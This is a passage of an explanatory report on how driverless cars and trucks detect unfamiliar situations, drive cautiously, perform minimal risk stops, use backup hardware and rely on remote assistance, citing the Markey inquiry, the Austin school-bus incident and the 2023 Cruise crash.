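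The benefit of a second monitor depends almost entirely on whether the two monitors' misses are unrelated. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of unfamiliar situations, and the second also misses four-fifths of those the first misses. The pair then misses about 4%, an improvement that hardly justifies twice the needless triggers. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor, and calls for an analysis of failures that could affect both. Engineers can give two monitors separate computers and power supplies, which guards against a hardware failure disabling both. It is much harder to ensure that two networks trained on similar roads miss different situations.

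Zimmermann and colleagues tested their object detector on a standard collection of everyday photographs, where it found 64.3% of the people. They then used various monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, to reject images in which the detector had probably missed someone. Three monitors that used only the detector's own features raised the share of people found in the remaining images to 65.5% at best. The comparison with DINO, an outside model, raised it to 84.5%, so DINO clearly added information that the detector's own features lacked.

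That advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. With the same threshold, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the images accepted by the DINO monitor, against 32.8% for the best of the other three. In the bad-weather images, the closest to driving, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%. The second model helped less on images unlike its training data, which is where a fallback most depends on it. A car also cannot simply reject an image, as the monitor did in this test, because it still has to act while the road ahead is uncertain.

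A monitor that does not need to identify objects avoids part of the problem. If lidar detects something solid in the car's path, the car can brake without knowing whether it is a sofa or a horse. This does not help with a closed lane, where the road surface may be clear for the first few hundred feet and the car must understand that the cones mean the lane is closed. A schedule of planned closures could provide that information without relying on the cameras. Waymo's recall remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better, though the company does not explain how they work. A schedule would not include a lane closed at short notice, such as for repairs to a burst water main.

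## Driving cautiously and stopping safely

A car that detects signs of trouble ahead has milder options than stopping. These conservative defaults include slowing down, leaving a longer gap, giving way, and taking another route.

Slowing down shortens a car's braking distance and gives it more time to observe a hazard before reaching it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 35 to 25 mph cuts it roughly in half. A longer gap protects against sudden braking by the vehicle in front, and giving way removes the need to predict whether another driver will yield. Rerouting avoids the hazard, as Waymo's flood restrictions were meant to do, but only if the car or its operator identifies the hazard early enough.

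### What constant caution costs

A developer could apply these defaults everywhere and do without a detector for unfamiliar situations, but the delays would soon become impractical. Suppose a car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic, with vehicles passing at random, one every six seconds on average. If the car insists on a gap of t seconds, its average wait in seconds is:

6 × (exp(t/6) − 1) − t

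| Gap required | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 18 seconds | 97 seconds |

Doubling the required gap makes the wait for it six times as long, and tripling it makes the wait 22 times as long. Longer following gaps also reduce the number of vehicles a lane can carry, from 1,800 an hour when they pass two seconds apart to 1,200 when they pass three seconds apart.

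Caution can also create danger. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which reports interviews with experts, gives the example of staying behind another vehicle, which may carry little risk at first but more as the traffic changes. If a robotaxi waits behind a double-parked van, the drivers behind it might be tempted to pull out into the oncoming lane. Drivers may also rear-end a car that brakes for something they can't see. Waymo's improvement on human drivers is much smaller for rear-end injury crashes than for those at intersections. Such braking could explain the difference, but the fact that a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it could explain it equally well.

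### Caution only where the estimates are weak

Zhou and colleagues designed their planner to be cautious only when its predictions are unreliable. It uses the set of prediction models described in the previous section and works in four steps:

1. Generate ten possible actions. Nine are smooth paths with different speeds and sideways positions, and the tenth is to brake to a stop as soon as possible.
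2. Play out each action in every prediction model and score the results. A collision costs 500 points. Jerky driving, straying from the route and missing the target speed cost smaller amounts.
3. Keep only the lowest score for each action.
4. Choose the action whose lowest score is highest.

The planner repeats this ten times a second. In symbols, if Q(a, m) is the score of action a in model m, it chooses the action a that maximises the minimum of Q(a, m) over all models. With invented scores from three models, the rule works like this:

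| Scene | Action | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Turn now | 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Familiar | Wait | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Rare | Turn now | 8, 5, 1 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Rare | Wait | 4, 4, 3 | 3.7 | 3 |

This planner turns in the familiar scene and waits in the rare one, without a rule that defines "rare". A planner that used the average would turn in both.

Zhou and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, on left turns across traffic. They created 300 cases that varied the other vehicles' positions, speeds and intentions, and gave the planner plenty of training data for some cases and none for others. They ran each case 50 times and compared the planner with an efficient planner, which takes the action with the best expected score, and an always-conservative planner, which avoids every place that another vehicle could physically reach.

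| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed, all cases | Rare cases | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 96.57% | 11.1 mph | 10.2 mph | 11.7 mph |
| Always conservative | 100% | 2.3 mph | 1.8 mph | 6.4 mph |
| Dynamically conservative | 100% | 8.8 mph | 3.5 mph | 11.1 mph |

The dynamic planner avoided collisions as well as the always-conservative planner, at almost four times the average speed. More prediction models make it more cautious, because each one adds another chance of a low score. With two models, it was collision-free in 99.2% of runs at 10.2 mph. The table shows its results with five. Using twenty slowed it to 7.1 mph without measurably improving safety.

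Zhou and colleagues recorded no collisions in 15,000 simulated turns, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a crash rate of up to one in 5,000 turns, which would be terrible for a taxi fleet. They also excluded cases in which no action could prevent a crash, and measured safety as the absence of collisions, so a car that never completed its turn could still count as safe. They accept that planning for the worst case can leave the car stuck, at least until its predictions improve.

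The split between rare and typical cases is also unclear. The average speeds imply that rare cases made up about 30% of the total for the dynamic planner but 89% for the always-conservative one. The rare and typical columns may therefore cover different sets of cases for each planner, so the overall figures are safer to compare.

### Choosing a place to stop

If cautious driving isn't enough, the automated driving system (ADS) begins a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). ISO describes its aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. The car may even break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a lane, if that reduces the risk. A typical manoeuvre has five steps:

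1. The ADS checks what still works. A car that has lost its view to the right can probably brake in its lane, but can't safely cross another lane to reach the shoulder.
2. It lists the stopping places within reach, using the map and whatever sensors remain. A shoulder on the map may be occupied. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), which deals with a driverless vehicle for the motorway hard shoulder, assumes an obstacle there about once a week.
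3. It estimates the risk of getting to each place and the risk of staying there.
4. It chooses a place and drives to it, and revises the choice if conditions change. Collision avoidance keeps running in parallel.
5. It warns other drivers, reports its status and holds the car still. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) recommends a way of holding the car that does not depend on electrical power.

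The third step requires an estimate of how long the car will be stuck:

total risk = risk of reaching the place + risk per minute there × minutes stopped

The following example uses invented figures in arbitrary units.

| Stopping place | Risk of reaching it | Risk per minute there | Total for 1 minute | Total for 20 minutes | Total for 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 41 | 241 |
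| Shoulder, 300 feet ahead | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 8 | 28 |
| Car park, half a mile ahead | 15 | 0.02 | 15 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

The lane is best for a one-minute stop, the shoulder for 20 minutes and the car park for two hours. A fault can change this ranking. If failing steering raised the risk of reaching the shoulder from 4 to 50, stopping in the lane would be better than driving to the shoulder for any wait under 27 minutes. Kröger and Brettin cite a similar argument that whether a stopped state is acceptable depends on how often cars enter it, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves it.

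When a hazard is very close, the ADS may have to choose between braking and steering round it. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated this choice 1,880 times at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. Stopping and steering through were almost equally difficult, and an intermediate mode, which could only reduce the harm, applied in 1.9% of the feasible conditions. This suggests that a car too late to stop at a T-junction will usually be too late to steer clear as well. The result depends on the shape of the junction and may not apply to a wide, straight road.

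### From a straight stop to the depot

The possible stops form a ladder. Each higher rung usually leaves the car in a better place but requires more of it to work.

| Stop | What the car needs | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes and basic stability | In its path, possibly across a lane line on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and knowledge of the lane | In its own lane |
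| Shoulder stop | The same, plus a view of the shoulder and any lane it must cross | Beside the traffic |
| Parking place | Most of its driving ability, perhaps at low speed | Away from the traffic |
| Depot | Enough ability to drive the whole way there | Where mechanics can repair it |

ISO 23793-1, the ISO standard for safe-stop manoeuvres, sorts them into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. It sets minimum requirements and tests for only the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. For each, it covers the car's speed, what the car must be able to detect, how the car controls its speed and direction, and where it may come to rest. In one of the tests, a person takes over partway through.

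ISO limits the standard to light-duty vehicles, so it doesn't cover heavy trucks. It also leaves out how an ADS detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. The finished requirements apply only to stops that leave a car in a traffic lane. A second part will cover shoulder stops, but Kröger and Brettin still cite it as a draft in 2026. Whether stopping in a lane is acceptable is a separate question. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues from public incidents that stopping alone does not make a driverless car safe among other road users.

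The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, uses only two categories, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". It prefers parking, but lists cases in which a stop in the car's path may be the best or only choice:

- A broken axle prevents the car from steering or controlling its speed properly.
- Several sensors that should agree give conflicting readings.
- A swarm of insects covers many sensors at once.
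- The road ahead has flooded, and the shoulder is blocked.
- Main power has failed in heavy traffic, and the reserve will run out before the car can reach the side.

In 2019 the consortium asked standards developers to define when a car should stop where it is rather than keep trying to park. ISO 23793-1 gives principles for choosing among types of stop, but no formula for this decision.

Even the simplest fallback, stopping in a straight line, is disputed. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that braking without analysing the surroundings can't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this unsafe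 even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. ISO's straight stop differs from this because the standard sets requirements for detection.

### Backup equipment

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup system. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the car by pulling hard on the wheel. An empty robotaxi has nobody to do this, so it needs a second way to brake and steer, a separate power supply, and another computer. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) concludes that an ADS needs redundancy in most of its elements, so that no single fault can keep it from reaching a minimal risk condition. Developers who start from an existing car also have to reassess its original parts, because the manufacturer may have set reliability targets for those parts assuming that a driver could step in.

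The power reserve a car needs depends on the kind of stop. If the computers, steering and brakes together use 1.5 kilowatts, a 15-second stop needs about 6 watt-hours. Ten minutes of creeping through a traffic jam to reach the shoulder needs 250 watt-hours, not counting the energy that moves the car. The consortium recommends that a car always keep enough power for a controlled stop from its current speed. A car that uses up its reserve looking for a better place to stop could lose the ability to stop under control.

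A backup computer also needs a path to follow. Kodiak AI, a developer of driverless trucks, plans this path before anything fails. Duvallet explains in *Fallback* that Kodiak's planner produces both a normal path and a fallback path. A separate safety computer controls the truck, and each truck will carry two of these computers. If the system detects a serious fault, the safety computer switches to the fallback path, so it doesn't need a new plan from equipment that may have just failed.

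Kodiak's software continually checks more than 1,000 safety-critical components, including tyres, wiring and the driving software. Its engineers practise fallbacks in simulation and deliberately cause faults on a test track, on curves and near objects. This description comes from the company itself and includes no figures for how often the fallback works.

Engineers disagree about whether the ADS should perform the manoeuvre. ISO treats it as a function of the ADS, while Brettin and colleagues propose a separate system dedicated to it. They are mainly concerned about a vehicle being driven remotely through roadworks, outside the conditions its ADS was designed for. If the connection dropped, the vehicle would have to rely on an ADS that already needed help there. A dedicated system would have a simpler task, but it would still have to perceive roadworks well enough to stop safely among them.

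### How far a car can go without its sensors

A stored path is useful only while it still matches the road. How long that is depends mainly on speed. Assume that a car takes half a second to react to a failure and then slows at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. With speed v in metres per second, the stopping distance is:

0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 2)

| | 30 mph | 65 mph |
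|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 13.4 | 29.1 |
| Distance before braking | 7 m | 15 m |
| Braking distance | 45 m | 211 m |
| Total distance | 52 m (170 feet) | 226 m (740 feet) |
| Total time | 7 seconds | 15 seconds |

The gentle rate gives drivers behind time to respond. Suppose a driver is following two seconds behind at 65 mph and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the car ahead slows gently, the driver has almost six seconds to start braking before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, the driver has less than one second. Drivers who follow more closely have less time.

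If all the cameras, lidar and radar fail at once, the car can still follow its stored path by measuring its own motion, but small errors build up. A half-degree error in its estimated direction makes it drift sideways by about 0.9 metres for every 100 metres it travels. A car 2 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the edge of the lane after about 92 metres.

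At 30 mph, the car needs 52 metres to stop, so it could aim for a place on the shoulder up to about 92 metres (300 feet) away, provided the shoulder is as wide as the lane. At 65 mph, it would drift about 2 metres before stopping, so it could not reliably stay in its own lane or reach a shoulder. If the error were only a tenth of a degree, the car could travel about 460 metres before drifting beyond its margin, so from 65 mph it could stop on the shoulder anywhere between 226 and 460 metres ahead.

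These distances allow only for drift. The stored path also does not include any vehicle that changes lanes after the sensors fail, and by the end of a stop from 65 mph, the information would be 15 seconds old. One working camera or radar that can detect the lane and the vehicles ahead would therefore make a large difference.

### When stopping is hard

Heavy trucks have less room for error. A truck 2.6 metres wide has only half a metre to spare on each side of the same lane, so with a half-degree error it could travel just 57 metres blind. A fully loaded 36-tonne truck has about 18 times the kinetic energy of a 2-tonne car at the same speed. A shoulder that can hold a car may leave part of a truck in traffic. Kröger and Brettin consider stopping in a motorway lane riskier than stopping on a city street, because the speed difference between the stopped vehicle and the traffic is greater. Sometimes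 a truck may do better to continue to the next exit at reduced speed.

Aircraft can't stop until they land. If an engine fails over the ocean, the aircraft has to keep flying to an airport, and regulators allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes that take them three hours' single-engine flying time from the nearest airport.

Engineers use several terms for these differences:

- A fail-safe system gives up its normal function after a fault but enters a safe state. A robotaxi that ends its trip by pulling over safely is fail-safe.
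- A fail-degraded system, in the terminology used by Brettin and colleagues, continues its function safely but less well, like a truck limping to an exit.
- A fail-operational system continues to perform its full function after a fault, as an airliner's flight controls must.

The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" can apply to different parts of the same vehicle. A robotaxi can be fail-safe as a whole only if it can still brake, and usually steer, after a fault, so those functions have to be fail-operational until it stops. The practical difference from an aircraft is how long these functions must keep working after the fault. For illustration, we can assume that the backup works when the main system fails and that it breaks down on average once per 10,000 hours of use.

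| Fallback | Time needed | Chance that the backup fails in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops from 65 mph | 15 seconds | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Truck drives 10 miles to an exit at 45 mph | 13 minutes | 1 in 45,000 |
| Airliner flies to a distant airport | 3 hours | 1 in 3,300 |

The same backup is therefore about 700 times more likely to fail in the airliner than in the car. With a second, independent backup, the chance that both fail during the three hours falls to about 1 in 11 million. This is one reason airliners have more than two flight-control computers. The Boeing 777 has three primary ones, each with three different types of processor.

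Different designs matter because identical backups can share the same fault. Kröger and Brettin point to the nuclear industry, where experience has shown that adding more copies of a safety system isn't enough to achieve extremely low failure rates. Their example is an emergency power supply with diesel generators of different designs.

The figures also assume that a backup failure is detected immediately. If the same backup breaks down once per 10,000 hours but engineers test it only every 100 hours, a failure will go unnoticed for 50 hours on average. The chance that the backup is already broken when the car needs it is then about 1 in 200, far higher than the chance that it fails during the stop. Continuous checks like Kodiak's reduce this risk if they test whether the backup can brake and steer.

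An operator can also choose routes on which a backup doesn't have to last as long. A truck on a motorway with a continuous, wide shoulder may need its backup for only 15 seconds. On a ten-mile bridge with no shoulder, it may need the backup all the way to the other side. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the operational design domain (ODD) to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end with an acceptable level of risk. The truck's ODD would then exclude the bridge unless the backup could get it across or the operator could justify a stop in the lane.

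## Asking a remote person for help

Companies employ people in distant offices to help cars start driving again after a safe stop, and to help paused cars, which may need just one fact before they can continue. The fullest public account of this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters. Each company described its own system and left out what it considered trade secrets.

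### One request from start to finish

Motional says that if its robotaxi arrived at a hotel where someone had coned off part of the pick-up area, the car would recognise the unusual layout, stop, and send a request to an office in Las Vegas. The request would include information about the scene and a proposed plan for getting past.

The person who takes the request sees the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and sensors. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what the automated driving system (ADS) plans to do next. Motional's staff cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

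The person can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blocked area. At other companies, some requests need only a yes or no, or a quick look at whether a passenger has left the car. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, and its software sends each request only to an agent certified for it.

The ADS then decides whether to use the answer. Waymo's letter describes a car that received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to cross the path. May Mobility's ADS can also adjust or delay a suggestion, and the company's software blocks expired commands.

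Waymo puts the average time between request and answer at "a matter of seconds". The ADS keeps driving during that time, and in most cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Interiano says an Aurora truck should still be safe if nobody answers, for example because it can pull off the freeway by itself.

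Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote help to phoning a friend. The car has to make the call, which matters in rare events. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, so a car that classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence sends no request. Waymo's cars do request help in some ambiguous situations that they could handle alone with high confidence, which gives a person the chance to catch some errors, but only if the software detects the ambiguity.

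### Remote driving and crews on the spot

Six of the seven companies say their staff cannot drive the cars remotely. Tesla allows this as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. They can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors or restart its systems.

If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but it is much more like driving than telling the car that an object is an empty bag. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

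Sometimes a person has to go to the car. Motional may send field staff when remote advice has not worked, and emergency responders sometimes have to move a stuck car themselves. At Waymo, a team based in the United States arranges towing and deals with the police and passengers. NTSB (2026) reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

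### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with their later answers to Markey's staff, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote worker's office, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
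|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Undisclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the office, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Undisclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 abroad | No, but has the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

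Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. Markey's office does not consider a foreign licence a substitute for an American one, because road rules differ between countries. Carter (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based operators.

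The objection about distance is weaker than the one about licences. A signal between the United States and the Philippines takes a tenth of a second longer than one within the United States, so a request and its answer take about a fifth of a second longer. That extra delay hardly matters if a person needs five seconds to look at the scene and reply, but it would matter a great deal to someone steering the vehicle remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard gives a limit on delay for remote assistance.

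A tired or hurried person could cause more delay or more errors than the network. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's shifts last less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and suspends anyone who makes a mistake until they have had more training. It also measures the accuracy and speed of their answers, and measuring speed could encourage them to answer too quickly.

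#### How many cars each person supports

Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of cars to agents, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the figures for a rough estimate. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars:

3,000 cars / 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

The number of cars on the road per agent was probably lower, since some of the fleet is always charging or under repair. But the 70 included people who handle collisions and towing.

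All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, and the rate is hard to estimate from staffing figures. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time and Waymo's 70 on-duty agents were busy half the time, they would answer about 700,000 requests a week, or one for every 6 miles the fleet drove. If they were busy 5% of the time, they would answer one for every 57 miles.

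### The wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote assistance happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB has published a preliminary account, based partly on video from a school bus.

The bus had stopped to pick up students in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and a 35 mph speed limit. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

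Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash.

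The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. The four vehicles that had already driven past might have made the bus look inactive. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it included two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" could answer either.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. A foreign licence is an unlikely explanation given the agent's location, since Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests a slow connection either. The car was stationary and the bus's signals stayed on throughout, so the agent should have been able to answer correctly even from a picture several seconds old.

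#### Why a second opinion can add errors

A remote person's answer can prevent a mistake or cause one, depending on how the ADS uses it. Suppose a car meets 1,000 school buses with active signals. On its own, the ADS would wrongly classify the signals as off at 10 of them. A remote person looking at the same buses would make that mistake at 5. These figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two make their mistakes independently.

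| When the car drives on | Wrong departures per 1,000 buses |
|---|---|
| It is sure that the signals are off | 10 |
| It is sure, or a person tells it that they are off | 15 |
| It is sure, and a person confirms it | 0.05 |

In this example, the person is twice as accurate as the car, but asking still raises the number of wrong departures by half if the answer can only release a car that would otherwise have waited. In Austin, the car had correctly chosen to wait, and the person's wrong answer released it. Requiring both to agree before the car leaves would be much safer, but a person would have to check even the buses the car was sure about, and more cars would wait for no reason. The benefit would also shrink if low sun or a dirty camera misled both the car and the person.

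All seven companies say that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works much better for some kinds of advice than for others. If a person suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the suggestion. But if the car requests help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the reply. It could still require more confirmation for risky answers, for example by asking a second person before it passes a vehicle that might be a school bus. If the signals are on, the law requires every driver to wait anyway.

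### When a stopped car may move again

After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the remote operator has the harder job of deciding whether the car should move at all. Kröger and Brettin analyse this decision for privately owned cars. They sort the causes of a stop into three groups, which affect what the operator has to find out.

The first group covers failures during driving within the operational design domain (ODD), such as a broken sensor, a lost radio connection or a sudden patch of ice. If part of the car has failed, the operator must check whether enough of it still works. The second group covers stops at the limits of the ODD. The operator needs to know whether conditions are back within those limits and likely to stay there, for instance because heavy rain has ended. The third group covers causes that the designers did not expect or consider, including passengers who behave wrongly. The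 operator may have no procedure to follow in these cases.

The operator then has three options: leave the car where it is, return it to normal traffic, or "limp" it to a better place. There is a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, but the connection could drop halfway, a faulty car could swerve into the next lane, and drivers who expect it to stay put could be surprised when it moves. On a hard shoulder, it may be best to leave the car there even if it works perfectly again, because it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. The operator usually has more time on a city street.

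Kröger and Brettin used chains of yes-or-no questions to work through five of their nearly 30 causes, in two sessions with up to eight participants. They assigned no probabilities, so the results show which decisions can arise but not how often. Many of the chains ended with the car back in traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. An operator may also have to choose between staying and moving when both carry unacceptable risks. In some cases the car would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design, so Kröger and Brettin ask whether someone should monitor cars continuously. Waymo's agents would not do this, because they respond only to requests.

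The operator also depends mainly on the stranded car for information. If its sensors or software caused the stop, the picture on the operator's screen may be wrong or incomplete. The request for help may come after a long quiet spell, when people tend to be slow to grasp a complex situation.

Regulation gives the operator little guidance. Under the European rules that Kröger and Brettin examine, a fully automated car may leave its stopped state only after its own checks, or a person, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO's standard always requires a person to be involved. Neither sets out how to get the car moving again. The European rules leave the procedure to the manufacturer's manual and do not cover a car whose fault remains or one that can still drive but has lost its backup power.

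National rules also differ. In Germany, a remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another one. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move the car away by itself, only a driver at the scene may do so.

### Why a remotely driven car must be able to stop by itself

Remote driving could help in places that an ADS cannot handle, such as roadworks outside its ODD. Brettin and colleagues mainly worry that the connection could drop partway through, leaving the car to an ADS that was not designed to drive there.

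A more reliable connection reduces the danger but cannot remove it. Engineers can fit a car with two radios on different networks, but the signal still depends on masts the carmaker doesn't control and on how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues conclude that no developer can guarantee a connection, and that a safety case should not depend on having one.

One proposal is to define a separate operational design domain (ODD) for remote operation. A remote person could drive or assist the car only in places and conditions where the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. If the signal were lost at roadworks, the car would then make a controlled stop. The limit would also apply to remote assistance, because an automated driving system (ADS) that follows advice into a place it was not designed for may be unable to perform that manoeuvre when the advice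 stops.

This proposal would remove much of the appeal of remote driving. If a car can't stop safely in a certain kind of roadworks, a remote driver would not be allowed to drive it there, however skilled the driver is. Brettin and colleagues mention possible exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster. One of them works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving, so the proposal comes partly from someone with a stake in the technology.

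Low speed reduces the problem. A car braking gently from Tesla's limit of 10 mph needs only about 7 metres to stop, compared with 52 metres from 30 mph. A remote driver can usually check that the next 7 metres are clear before moving. The limit does not help on a railway crossing, where the car has to keep going.

### Occasional advice or the real plan for rare events

The companies present remote help as occasional and advisory. Waymo says that its cars now send far fewer requests per mile, and that an agent's answer is often unnecessary by the time it arrives. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests progress with obstacles, but their share of interactions could have fallen even if the total number of interactions rose.

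Critics answer that the industry really relies on remote people to deal with rare events. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, writes that all robotaxis have remote drivers, by which he means that the people who assist the cars remotely share responsibility for the driving. He expects this to last and thinks the car and the remote person should be judged together on whether they are acceptably safe. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. But Markey (2026), in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, accepts that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

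A car that needs a remote person's help once every 1,000 miles drives itself almost all the time. But if it also meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, a person may be dealing with every one of those situations. A low rate of requests per mile is therefore weak evidence that the software can handle rare events.

The crash record doesn't separate the two explanations either, because Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes was achieved by cars supported by remote staff. By Koopman's test, it is good evidence for the combination of cars and staff, at the staffing levels of the time, but it doesn't show how the cars would do if the staff's answers were late or wrong.

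Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it could publish figures that would go a long way towards settling the question:

- requests per 1,000 miles, by type, with the share that the ADS resolved before anyone answered
- the share of answers that changed what the car did
- the share of answers that were wrong, and how many of those the car rejected
- the longest waits as well as the average, since an average of a few seconds can hide a backlog like the one during the San Francisco blackout

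The most informative test would replay recorded requests in simulation and withhold the answer. If nearly all the cars waited somewhere safe, remote staff would mainly be keeping the service moving, as the companies say. If many drove into danger or stopped in bad places, the staff would be essential to safety, and regulators would have good reason to set standards for their training and numbers. Developers could repeat the test with deliberately wrong answers to measure how often the ADS catches them.

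In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules would probably be the most useful. A rule on location would not have prevented the error in Austin, because the agent was already in the United States.

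## When a stop causes harm, and what the rules require

If nobody can get a stopped car moving again, other people have to cope with it. Treating a stop as safe assumes that a stationary car is low-risk, which is mostly true of the collisions it might cause, since it can't drive into anyone. Tandon and colleagues point out that it also assumes the traffic around the car will be able to adapt, which an ambulance crew in a narrow street may be unable to do.

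The usual definitions of a minimal risk condition (MRC) cover only the risk of a crash, so they leave out this kind of harm. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it can meet these definitions even if the delay worsens a patient's chances.

The harm depends heavily on where and when the car stops. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a city street for ten minutes, and emergency vehicles use that street twice a day. The average number of emergency vehicles it holds up is:

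2 per day × 10 minutes / 1,440 minutes per day ≈ 0.014

About one such stop in 72 would delay an emergency vehicle. At the scene of a major emergency, where an emergency vehicle might arrive every two minutes, the same stop would delay five of them. Emergency scenes also contain many things that lower driving software's confidence, such as flashing lights, cones and people walking in the road. A car that stops whenever its software has low confidence will therefore tend to stop where stopping does the most harm.

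### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In the best-known case, the serious mistake came after the car had stopped. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before its final stop, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) order suspending Cruise's permits. The woman survived with serious injuries.

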